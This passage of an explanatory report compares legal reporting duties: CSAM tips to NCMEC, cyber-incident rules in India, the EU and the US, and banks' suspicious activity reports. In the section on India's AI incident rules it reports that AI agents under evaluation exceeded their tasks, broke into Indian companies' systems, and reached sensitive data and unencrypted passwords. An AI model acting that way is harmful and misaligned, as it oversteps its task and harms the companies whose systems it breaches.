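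Some companies leave their suspicions out of their reports because a wrong guess could damage a prosecution. Others include them but tell the police to check them, which Grossman and colleagues consider a sensible compromise.

Companies also report too much. If a moderator sees an explicit picture of a 22-year-old who could be 17, the safest choice is to report it, because the company may have broken the law by not reporting it if the person turns out to be 17. Companies also report images that people share as jokes or in outrage. The reporting form has a box for marking these as possible memes, but companies often leave it blank. An officer may then get a warrant to open a file and find a picture that the police have already seen hundreds of times.

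It is hard to say what share of the reports are worthless. Estimates of the share that lead to an arrest in the United States range from 5% to 7.6%, but a report can help a child without anyone being arrested. One local officer called 90% of the reports he received "garbage", even though a task force had already screened them. An officer in a better-funded department thought very few were useless. The value of a report therefore depends partly on how much time the police have to follow it up.

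Few companies hear what became of their reports, because busy officers rarely send feedback. One employee at a company new to reporting told Stanford Internet Observatory researchers that it was best to over-report, then asked whether that was right. The observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* recommends that an organisation other than NCMEC publish a list of the most important fields on the reporting form. This would give companies the advice they need without it looking like a government instruction.

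### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning material it had gathered to train its own models, and none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. The increase in reports is therefore a poor measure of how fast AI-generated abuse images were spreading.

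NCMEC's "generative AI" category includes AI-generated images, sexual conversations with chatbots, and real photographs that a company found in its training data. Riana Pfefferkorn, who co-wrote the 2024 study, complained on the website of Stanford CIS, a research centre, that neither the *New York Times* nor NCMEC had explained this when they publicised the early figures. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, nearly 80% of the "generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM.

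The reports were also useless to the police. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that they contained "very little to almost no information" about where the images came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online (The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026). Without these details, NCMEC could not ask websites to remove the images, and police had no suspects. The law did not require Amazon to provide them.

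Amazon replied that it had obtained the data from outside sources and did not have the information an actionable report needs. It told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, and that it had kept the channel separate so that these reports would not dilute its other reports. It also said it had used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, which produced many false positives.

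Amazon later had people check the 1,098,047 training-data reports and found that only 4,376 involved CSAM. It retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%. Without those, the CyberTipline's total for 2025 would have been about 20.2 million, slightly lower than in 2024 instead of higher.

The scanner's error rate per item may still have been tiny. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If it scanned two billion, the software wrongly flagged about one in every 1,800. But CSAM was so rare in the data that even this rate produced 250 false reports for each correct one.

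Amazon's photo-storage service, by contrast, had people verify matches, and it reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025. Those reports also concerned particular customers, whereas the training data was not linked to any customer.

The law probably did not require Amazon to report the training-data matches before anyone had looked at them. The duty begins with actual knowledge of an apparent crime. Amazon's scanner was deliberately loose and 99.6% of its matches were wrong, so a match alone seems to fall well short of that standard. Amazon had a reason not to check first, because looking at possible abuse images is distressing work and there were more than a million of them. But it did eventually check them, after NCMEC had received them all.

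Amazon also gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed material, although it had said in January 2026 that it lacked the data for an actionable report. Apparently it could find out more about at least some of the sources than its original reports suggested. It has since changed its scanner to reduce false positives and promised to include useful details when it has them.

Other AI companies sent better reports than Amazon. McNulty said that their AI-related reports were few and contained enough detail to pass on to the police. According to NCMEC, companies other than Amazon filed more than 12,000 reports about training data in 2025. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found possible CSAM in training data and reported it, while Anthropic said that it searched but had not reported any.

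NCMEC named 12 companies that each filed at least 100 reports in 2025 and omitted the information needed to locate the offence from more than half of them. The list included Amazon's AI division; Character Technologies, which runs chatbots; Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software; and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. NCMEC said that Amazon's and xAI's reports had improved significantly by early 2026.

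### Meta's tips and its defence

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, faced complaints about its reports when New Mexico took it to trial in February 2026. The state claimed that Meta's services let adults reach children and obtain sexual images from them. An officer on the state's task force testified that tips from Meta to the task force had doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators*. Many lacked the images, videos or messages they referred to, and some didn't describe a crime. Officers suspected that Meta's automated tools were flagging too much in order to avoid penalties.

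Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators* reports that investigators found many ordinary conversations between teenagers among the tips and still had to review each one by hand.

Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal reporting law for the volume of reports (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). This is a reasonable defense for enticement reports, because since the REPORT Act a company must decide whether a conversation amounts to an apparent crime. That is much harder than matching an image to a list, and a missed report can cost the company $1 million. The defense is weaker for reports that lack evidence, because the law lets Meta attach the relevant messages and images. The officers were also witnesses in their own state's case against Meta, and nobody has published an independent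 count of how many of Meta's tips were useless.

### Companies that report little or nothing

Apple filed 267 reports in 2023, although it has many products that store or carry users' material. Facebook filed 17.8 million, more than 60,000 times as many. Facebook probably puts far more effort into looking for CSAM, so the report counts do not show how much each company had. Telegram, a messaging service that was not searching for CSAM, filed none. Over 2,000 companies had registered with the CyberTipline by 2025, but just over 300 reported anything that year, and five of them accounted for more than 75% of all reports.

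Some of the others may have had nothing to report, but the law also gives companies a reason not to look. Grossman and colleagues heard of a company that tried out PhotoDNA, Microsoft's image-matching service, which in 90 minutes flagged more possible CSAM, including many false positives, than the company's moderators could have reviewed in eight months. A company that switches on a scanner may suddenly have thousands of cases to check, report and preserve, and it can avoid that work by leaving the scanner off. NCMEC's list of companies that send poor reports doesn't remove this incentive, because it excludes companies that file fewer than 100 reports.

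End-to-end encryption can prevent a company from searching messages for abuse material, even if it wants to. Only the sender and recipient can read an encrypted message, so the company can't use its servers to compare the contents with a list of known images. Internal documents from the New Mexico trial show that Meta executives were worried about this as early as 2019. Meta says it has since built safety tools that work with encryption.

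Platforms that encrypt messages can still file reports. WhatsApp, for example, filed about 4% of all company reports in 2023, presumably because users can report messages they receive and the company can scan profile pictures.

Meta began encrypting private messages on Facebook by default in December 2023, just before the 2024 fall in reports. Encryption may therefore explain part of the drop of 7 million incidents that bundling does not account for. But the change in counting came at about the same time, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how many of the missing incidents stopped happening and how many Meta could no longer see.

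## Cyber incident reports and customer records: India, the EU and the United States

Cloud providers also have to report crimes against them. If hackers break into a provider's servers, the authorities want to know quickly, because the same hackers may be attacking other companies. India gives companies six hours to report. It also makes cloud providers keep identity records on all their customers, whereas the 2024 US proposal would have required them only for foreign customers.

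### India's directions of April 2022

India's incident-reporting rules come from the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency. Its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), dated 28 April, require companies and government bodies to report 20 types of incident within six hours of noticing them or being told about them. The earlier standard was "as early as possible", according to the Internet Society (2022).

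The list of reportable incidents is very broad. It includes data breaches and ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays), but also phishing, fake mobile apps and "suspicious activities" affecting cloud or AI systems. Strangers probe a large cloud provider's servers all day, so a provider that read the list literally could have something to report almost constantly.

A second duty applies only to data centres, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual servers, and virtual private network (VPN) companies. A VPN company passes a customer's internet traffic through its own server, so that websites see the server's address instead of the customer's. All these companies must record:

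- the customer's validated name, address and phone numbers
- the dates of hire and the internet addresses the customer used
- the email address, internet address and time at registration
- the customer's purpose in hiring the service
- the customer's "ownership pattern"

Providers must keep the records for at least five years after the customer leaves, compared with two years under the US proposal. They don't routinely send the records to CERT-In, but CERT-In can demand them when it investigates an incident.

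The requirement to record a customer's purpose for hiring the service is unusual. An investigator could compare the stated purpose with what the customer actually did. But the directions require providers to validate only names, addresses and phone numbers, so a provider can probably record whatever purpose the customer gives.

All organisations must also keep system logs for 180 days and set their clocks by government time servers or an equally accurate source. In 2022, anyone who didn't comply risked up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,300), or both. The Jan Vishwas Act of 2023 raised the maximum fine to 10 million rupees (about $120,000). Even the higher fine is small for a large cloud provider, but the prison term might worry its managers.

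### Objections, clarifications and a delay

Eleven industry organisations wrote to CERT-In on 26 May 2022, according to Security Today's *New cyber security rule to make doing business in India tougher*. They warned of "a disjointed approach to cybersecurity across jurisdictions" (quoted in Sur 2022). One signatory, the Information Technology Industry Council, separately objected to the six-hour reporting limit, the broad list of incidents, and the rules on logs and clocks.

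The six-hour limit is a problem because the engineers who understand an attack are busy stopping it. They may not even know yet whether they are dealing with an attack or a fault. CERT-In partly answered this in May, in a set of questions and answers. CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* lets a company report what it knows within six hours and send the rest "within reasonable time". It also softened several other points:

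| Point | The directions | The FAQs |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents due within six hours | All 20 types | Listed incidents that are also severe attacks on public infrastructure, data breaches or leaks, large-scale or very frequent incidents, or incidents affecting people's safety |
| Location of logs | India | Abroad is acceptable if the company can produce them in reasonable time |
| VPNs that must keep customer records | All VPN providers | Only those serving the general public, so a company's internal VPN is exempt |
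| "Ownership pattern" | Not defined | The type of customer, with brief details of its key managers |
| Punishment | Possible for any breach | For deliberate breaches |

This rule is much more workable, but the FAQs state that they are "not a legal document", so a cautious company would still have reason to report every listed incident within six hours.

The FAQs also made duplicate reports more likely. Any organisation that notices an incident must report it and can't transfer that duty by contract. If hackers steal a bank's data from a cloud server that an outside contractor manages, the bank, the contractor and the cloud provider may each have to report the theft. CERT-In would then have to work out that the three reports describe one event. According to Linklaters' *India*, a law-firm briefing, the FAQs extend the duty to foreign companies that serve Indian customers, so some of those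 reports could come from abroad.

On 27 June 2022, the day the directions took effect, CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave small and medium-sized firms until 25 September to comply. Cloud, data-centre and VPN companies of every size got the same extension for validating customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, but larger ones had to start keeping the other records immediately.

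### The VPN companies that removed their servers

Some VPN companies sell privacy by promising not to keep records of their users, so the directions threatened their main product. ExpressVPN announced on 2 June 2022 that it would remove its Indian servers. Inc42's *VPN Guidelines* (2022) reports that Surfshark did the same and that NordVPN chose to remove its servers on 26 June, the day before the rules took effect. MediaNama (2022), an Indian technology-policy publication, warned that Indian users might be left with worse services.

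The companies could keep their Indian customers. ExpressVPN said people in India could still connect through servers abroad and receive an Indian internet address, according to The Record's *ExpressVPN pulls servers out of India over cybersecurity law* (2022). So India lost servers that its authorities could have inspected, and it probably did not gain the customer records. CERT-In considers its directions applicable to foreign companies too, but they are hard to enforce against a company with no equipment in the country.

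A cloud provider with a building full of AI chips can't leave a country so cheaply, but a customer who doesn't want to disclose a purpose or an owner can leave cheaply by renting chips in another country.

SnTHostings, a smaller provider that sells VPNs and virtual servers, challenged the directions' legality in the Delhi High Court. In September 2022 the judge gave CERT-In four weeks to reply, according to Inc42's *SnTHostings Sues Indian Govt, Challenges Legality Of VPN Rules* (2022).

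### How many companies complied

The best evidence on compliance comes from a freedom-of-information request described in MediaNama's *No details on how many entities have complied with CERT-In’s cybersecurity directions* (2023). CERT-In replied that it did not know how many organisations had complied and had not generally asked them, but that 1,227 had registered or updated a contact person between 28 June 2022 and 31 January 2023. India has more than 1.4 million active companies, so fewer than one in a thousand had completed what is probably the easiest task in the directions.

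CERT-In also disclosed that only 15 organisations had reported an incident within six hours. The low number may reflect poor compliance, but it doesn't show how many others reported late or how many had an incident to report. Companies may also have concluded from the FAQs that the six-hour limit did not apply to them.

The government's incident totals give a very different impression, rising from 1.15 million in 2023 to 1.87 million in 2024 and about 2.4 million in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026). The totals cover incidents that the government "observed" or recorded, and CERT-In may have found many of them itself. The government's count of more serious events is far smaller. After the directions took effect, it told the Parliament of India that it had counted 47 data leaks and 142 data breaches in five calendar years, including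 both those reported to CERT-In and those CERT-In had tracked. India had over 800 million internet users in 2022, so it is hard to believe that 189 was close to the true number.

In November 2023 the Indian government exempted CERT-In from freedom-of-information requests without explaining why, according to Vumetric's *India's CERT given exemption from Right To Information requests* (2023). Separate rules now require telecoms companies to report incidents to the central government within six hours, in addition to reporting to CERT-In, according to Agrawal's *Report cybersecurity cases within 6 hrs* (2024).

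### India's new rules on AI incidents

In June 2026, CERT-In issued guidelines that require technology suppliers, including cloud providers, to report weaknesses in their products as well as attacks. Under the 2022 FAQs, companies did not have to report a weakness by itself. Suppliers must now immediately tell CERT-In and every affected Indian customer about any weakness that scores at least 7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, according to Mondaq's *CERT-In’s New AI-Vulnerability Guidelines* (2026). This lets customers protect themselves, but one careless customer could reveal the weakness to attackers before the supplier has written a fix.

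CERT-In followed with guidelines on auditing AI systems on 4 November. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* reports that they apply the six-hour limit to AI-related security incidents and sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that CERT-In did not state the guidelines' legal basis, when they apply or what happens to organisations that ignore them. The six-hour duty does have a legal basis, because the 2022 directions already listed attacks on AI systems as reportable incidents.

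Incidents in which the AI system is the attacker are a harder case. In October, CERT-In disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had exceeded their tasks and broken into Indian computer systems. The Indian Express reports that one agent, working with information from an American company, reached sensitive data at a Noida IT firm that had once worked for that company. In another incident, agents obtained an Indian company's unencrypted passwords. A senior official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed the models involved.

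CERT-In said it had learned of such incidents from "multiple voluntary disclosures". But it had said in its FAQs that the 2022 directions cover "any entity whatsoever" and that whoever notices an incident must report it. On that reading, an AI developer that discovers its agent has broken into an Indian company must report it within six hours, so the disclosure would not be voluntary. Either CERT-In reads its rule more narrowly, or it preferred not to threaten companies that had come forward. Knowing which would help developers, who could discover a break-in before the victim does.

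### How the EU defines a significant incident

The European Union avoids some of India's difficulties by limiting the duty to "significant" incidents and asking for the information in stages. The NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires three steps:

| Deadline | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after it becomes aware of a significant incident | An early warning, including whether it suspects an attack and whether other countries may be affected |
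| 72 hours after it becomes aware | A first assessment of how serious the incident is |
| One month after the 72-hour report | A final report on the cause, the effects and the response |

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 defines a "significant" incident for cloud providers, data centres and several other kinds of digital company. A cloud provider must report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report if the service is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. A provider with 2,000 EU users must therefore report if 101 of them are affected for that long, and the million-user limit applies only to providers with more than 20 million.

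An incident that doesn't interrupt service is still significant if it causes, or could cause, a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the company's yearly turnover, whichever is lower. The theft of trade secrets also counts, so a company that serves its own AI model would probably have to report the theft of the model's weights. A suspected malicious act counts too if it compromises the security of data connected with a cloud service.

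Most of these tests depend on facts that an engineer can look up, such as how long a service was down and for how many users, so they leave much less to argue about than "suspicious activities". But a provider that hosts one customer's enormous training run could lose the whole run without affecting 5% of its users, and would then have to rely on the financial test or the tests for malicious acts. The financial test is harder to apply in the first 24 hours, because a company rarely knows the cost of an attack so early.

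### The unfinished American rule

In 2022, the United States passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires companies in important industries to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. But the duty begins only when CISA issues a final rule, which it has repeatedly delayed. The agency first expected to finish the rule in October 2025, then moved the date to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025).

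The proposed version would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). If each sent one report a year, CISA would receive more than 860 a day. According to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), commenters complained that the definition of an incident would flood the agency with unimportant reports. They also wanted the agency to do more to align the rule with other reporting duties, and worried about how much sensitive information victims would have to hand over.

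CISA scheduled public meetings on these points for March and April 2026 but postponed them when its parent department ran out of funding, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). It held them in June. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, thought the rule might finally be taking shape. ExecutiveGov (2026) reported that the agency expected to issue the rule in September, but it was still unfinished on 21 September, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026).

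### Reports of incidents that hardly mattered

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lends some support to the commenters' fear of a flood of reports. Since May 2018 it has required organisations to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That exception is narrow, and fines for failing to report can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

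The UK Information Commissioner's Office received about 14,000 reports in the first year of the GDPR, when Britain was still in the EU, up from about 3,300 the year before, according to its *GDPR: One year on* (2019). It had closed more than 12,000 of the cases. Over 82% of those required no action from the organisation, and fewer than 0.5% led to a fine or an improvement plan.

A report that needs no action may still be useful, for instance if the organisation had already fixed the problem or the regulator is looking for a pattern, so 82% is at best an upper estimate of the waste. The regulator's staff saw over-reporting more directly in the summer of 2018, when about 500 organisations a week called its breach line. Roughly a third decided, after talking to an officer, that their breach did not need reporting. Other regulators could also use short phone calls to prevent many unnecessary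 reports.

American companies also reported too much when they had little time to judge an incident. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required most listed companies to disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor. They do this under Item 1.05, a heading the Commission added to Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events. In January 2024, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise each used the new heading to disclose that Russian state hackers had read some employees' emails, but said the incident had not materially affected their operations. Other companies made similar filings. In May 2024, the Commission's head of corporate disclosure, Erik Gerding, asked companies to report immaterial incidents, and those they had not yet assessed, under a different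 heading because investors might otherwise confuse them with serious ones.

The four days begin only when a company decides that an incident is material, so the deadline did not force these companies to file so early. They may have filed early, even if they had very little to tell investors, so that the Commission could not later accuse them of taking too long to decide.

Duplicate recipients add to the work. Suppose hackers steal personal data from a listed cloud provider that operates in India, Europe and the United States:

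| Recipient | What starts the clock | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In | Noticing the incident | 6 hours |
| An EU country's cybersecurity authority | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours |
| A data-protection authority | Becoming aware of a breach of personal data | 72 hours |
| American investors | Deciding that the incident is material | 4 business days |

CIRCIA would add another 72-hour report. Under the GDPR, a cloud provider normally tells its business customers about a breach of their data, and each customer then decides whether to report it to the authority. A theft from one provider with 1,000 business customers could therefore produce 1,000 privacy reports about the same event.

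In November 2025, the European Commission proposed reducing these burdens through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Organisations would have to report a breach to the data-protection authority only if it was likely to cause a "high risk" to people, and they would have 96 hours to report it instead of 72. They would send reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and several other laws through a single online entry point run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

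The higher threshold would probably reduce minor reports the most, since 24 extra hours won't help a company that doesn't know what counts as a risk. But regulators would no longer learn of small breaches, which can reveal a common weakness when many companies suffer them. A single entry point would avoid this problem, but it would help much less if each law still required different information about the same attack.

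### The victims of Hive

Investigators can rarely measure how many victims fail to report a cyberattack, but the FBI was able to do so with Hive, a criminal group that extorted more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries. In July 2022 the FBI secretly got into the group's computer systems. It could see whom Hive was attacking, and gave more than 300 of those victims the keys to unlock their files. When the US government announced the operation in January 2023, the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement.

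At that rate, there were about five victims for every one that came forward. The figure is more trustworthy than most estimates of under-reporting because the list of victims came from the criminals rather than from a survey that victims could decline to answer. But it covers only one criminal group over seven months. Some foreign victims may also have reported to their own police without the FBI hearing of it, in which case the true share who reported was higher.

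Most American victims had no general legal duty to tell law enforcement, so the 20% reporting rate among Hive's victims mainly reflects voluntary reporting. Many had reasons to keep quiet, such as embarrassment, fear of lawsuits or a ransom they had already paid. CIRCIA's 24-hour deadline for reporting ransom payments is aimed at these victims. If the FBI infiltrates another ransomware group after that rule takes effect, it can compare the share of covered victims who reported with Hive's 20%.

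## Banks' suspicious activity reports

Heim and colleagues used banks as the model when they suggested that cloud providers report on their customers. American banks have had reporting duties since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which limits bank secrecy in order to expose money laundering, the process of passing criminal money through the financial system until it looks legal. Banks send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, which keeps them in a database that police and prosecutors can search.

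Unlike most of Hive's American victims, banks are legally required to report, are inspected regularly and can face large fines. They file millions of reports a year, so much of the research on banks is about whether fear of fines makes their reports less useful.

### Two duties side by side

A bank files a currency transaction report when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash. It files a suspicious activity report (SAR) on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that something is wrong. This covers money from crime, attempts to evade the reporting rules, and transactions that make no apparent sense for that customer, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

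| | Currency transaction report | Suspicious activity report |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than $10,000 in cash in one business day | A suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more |
| Deadline | 15 days | 30 days after the bank detects the facts, or 60 if it has no suspect |
| May the bank tell the customer? | Yes | No |
| Reports in fiscal year 2022 | 20.6 million | 4.3 million |
| Reports in fiscal year 2025 | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |

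The yearly totals come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and include reports from casinos, money-transfer companies and other businesses. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million SARs for the calendar year, about 2.2 million of them from banks and credit unions. The calendar year and the fiscal year are offset by only three months, so the two totals probably differ because the reports were counted differently.

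"Reason to suspect" is a demanding standard because a bank can break the law by missing something it should have noticed. Online platforms, by contrast, have to report child sexual abuse material only once they have actual knowledge of it.

The ban on telling a customer about a suspicious activity report (SAR) stops a launderer from moving the money before the police arrive, but it also means that an innocent customer never gets to explain. A legal safe harbour generally prevents customers from suing a bank over a SAR, even a mistaken one, but it doesn't protect a bank that fails to file. A bank in doubt therefore risks almost nothing by filing, while it could be fined for not doing so.

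### Splitting deposits

A drug dealer with $27,000 in cash can split it into three deposits of $9,000. If he makes them all on one day and the bank knows they are his, it must add them together and file a currency report. If he spreads them over three days, it doesn't have to. Investigators call splitting deposits to avoid a report "structuring", and it is a crime even when the money is honestly earned. Launderers often hire other people, known as smurfs, to make the deposits.

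Customers can avoid the report required for cash transactions above $10,000 by splitting their cash into smaller amounts, and if the threshold were lowered, they would split it further. The suspicious activity report (SAR), introduced in 1996, covers such cases. For example, a bank should report three deposits of $9,000 because they look like an attempt to stay below $10,000 and together exceed the SAR threshold of $5,000. Regulators deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not plan around it.

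Vague criteria for suspicious activity also put honest customers under suspicion. A restaurant that takes in $9,000 in cash every day will make the same deposits as a careful launderer, so bank staff have to investigate to tell them apart.

A launderer who splits money among three banks is harder to catch because each bank sees one ordinary deposit. Similarly, two cloud providers might each see half of a divided training run. Banks are allowed to share information with each other to detect laundering, but filers mentioned such sharing in only about 65,000 SARs in fiscal year 2025, or 1.4% of the total. FinCEN can connect the three deposits only if at least some of the banks report them.

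Banks have asked for higher reporting thresholds. According to GAO, doubling the thresholds for both reports would have cut currency reports by 65% in 2018 but SARs by only 21%. Police agencies generally worried about losing information, while some industry associations welcomed the saving.

### Why a higher fine can make reports worse

The best-known argument against heavy fines comes from the economist Előd Takáts. His paper *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006; journal version 2011) presents what he describes as the first formal model of money-laundering enforcement. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when a wolf appeared.

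In the model, a bank can pay to examine a transfer and get a private signal, sometimes wrong, about whether it is laundering. The bank can't pass on everything it has learned, so the government agency sees only whether the bank has filed a report. The agency then decides how thoroughly to investigate. The cost of investigating rises steeply with thoroughness, so the agency can't look closely at everything.

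If the agency proves that a transfer was laundering and the bank had not reported it, the bank pays a fine. The bank pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer. Nor can it defend itself by showing that the transfer had looked harmless, because nobody can reconstruct afterwards exactly what the bank knew. A bank that has examined a transfer and cares only about money will therefore report it when

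chance of guilt × chance that the agency finds out × fine > cost of filing

In an invented example, a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering. Its signal is right 90% of the time, so it flags 90 of the 100 laundering transfers and 990 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. One in 12 of the 1,080 flagged transfers is laundering, compared with ten of the 8,920 unflagged transfers, or one in 892.

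Filing a report costs $100, and the agency has a 1% chance of discovering laundering that the bank did not report. The bank will report a flagged transfer if the fine exceeds $120,000, because at that level the expected fine (1/12 × 1/100 × $120,000) equals the $100 cost of filing. For an unflagged transfer the threshold is $8.92 million, and above it the bank will report even the transfers it thinks are innocent.

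Now let the agency investigate 540 transfers properly, choosing at random among the reports, or among all transfers if there are no reports:

| Fine | What the bank reports | Reports | Share that are laundering | Laundering caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Nothing | 0 | None | About 5 cases |
| $1 million | Flagged transfers | 1,080 | 1 in 12 | About 45 cases |
| $10 million | Everything | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | About 5 cases |

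With the highest fine, the bank reports every transfer, so the agency learns nothing from a report. It catches no more laundering than if the bank reported nothing, and the bank has spent $1 million on filing. The agency in Takáts' model has no fixed limit of 540 cases and adjusts its effort to the evidence, but he reaches the same ranking.

The fine also has to be high enough to make the bank examine transfers. If examining a transfer costs $9, examining transfers and reporting the flagged ones costs an average of $19.80 per transfer. In return, the bank avoids a 0.009% chance of a fine (1% of transfers are laundering, the bank flags 90% of those, and the agency would have discovered 1% of them). This is worth doing only if the fine is at least $220,000, so any fine between $220,000 and $8.92 million works in this example.

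That range of fines can disappear if filing becomes too cheap, leaving no fine that makes the bank both careful and selective. If software cuts the cost of a report to $1 while examining a transfer still costs $9, the bank does not examine transfers when the fine is below $100,000 and reports everything when the fine is higher.

Takáts proposes several remedies, the simplest of which is to lower the fine. If no fine would work, the government could charge banks a fee for each report. The reason for a fee is that each extra report makes the others less informative, and the bank that files it doesn't bear that harm. In the example, a $99 fee would restore the original range. The government could return the money to the industry, as long as each bank still paid more when it filed more.

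Takáts also suggests a period without fines for banks that report well. This would protect banks that sometimes report too little, whereas the existing safe harbour protects banks that report too much and so encourages defensive filing.

Counterintuitively, he concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The agency will then investigate harder, which raises the chance of discovery, and a bank responds to that chance multiplied by the fine. If the chance in the example doubles to 2%, the highest workable fine halves to $4.46 million. If a legislature reacts to a terrorist attack by raising both the fine and the chance of discovery, banks may file many useless reports.

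The fee would be hard to defend politically, because the government would be charging banks for reporting crimes. It would also discourage some useful reports, since banks would pay the same for good reports as for bad ones. A bank that knows it will not face fines for a year may save money by examining fewer transfers. Takáts presents the remedies as ideas for debate.

### Evidence from the United States and Italy

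Takáts tested the model against US data. Fines and related payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of suspicious activity reports that banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimated laundering hardly changed.

In 2005, FinCEN warned that banks seemed increasingly convinced that they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. Greg Baer, who led a bank trade group, made a similar complaint to the Senate in January 2018 (*Testimony of Greg Baer*), comparing banks to police officers whose superiors are most likely to suspend or fire them for not writing a ticket.

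The American figures fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. Investigators had new priorities after September 2001, which could have reduced prosecutions even if the reports had been excellent. The duty to file SARs was only a few years old, so part of the growth in filings came from banks setting up their systems. Nobody can measure laundering well enough to know that it stayed constant.

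*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) had much better data, covering 736 banks in Italy in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which were inspected. Italy's financial intelligence agency rates every report from 0 to 5 for risk, so the researchers could check whether banks sent more reports after an inspection and whether the additional reports had lower ratings.

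One study compared each inspected bank's suspicious activity reports just before and after the inspection with those of uninspected banks over the same period. It gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region and earlier reporting. Inspections increased the number of reports by about 18%. High-risk and low-risk reports rose by similar amounts, and the high-risk share did not change significantly.

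Nearly all the increase came from banks that inspectors later disciplined, with penalties from a reprimand to a fine. Inspections without consequences had little effect. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions*, added data on what investigators did with the reports and again found that some of the additional reports were useful.

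This is the best available evidence that more enforcement does not necessarily make reports worse. However, the authorities did not choose banks at random, so the inspected banks may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. The researchers also worked for the Bank of Italy and its intelligence agency, which carried out the inspections.

The results do not refute Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting when banks are doing too little. Italian banks may well have been doing too little, since in half of the study's observations a bank filed two or fewer reports in a quarter. The researchers also counted a letter and a large fine as the same kind of action, so they could not test whether very large fines do harm.

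Unlike the bank in Takáts' model, Italian banks also rate the risk of each report from 1 to 5, which should help the agency pick out the serious cases. But after an inspection, banks gave more of their reports a high rating, while the agency's own ratings hardly changed. Gara and colleagues suggest that banks either had come to see their reports as riskier or wanted to look more diligent. If banks exaggerate their ratings under pressure, the ratings won't stop excessive reporting from obscuring the serious cases.

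Gara and colleagues cite a comparison by Unger and van Waarden that is less favourable to the American approach. When both countries gave banks more discretion over what to report, reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where regulators relied on educating banks. In the United States, where regulators relied on harsh penalties, banks sent more reports, but the reports did not become more informative.

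### What the police do with the reports

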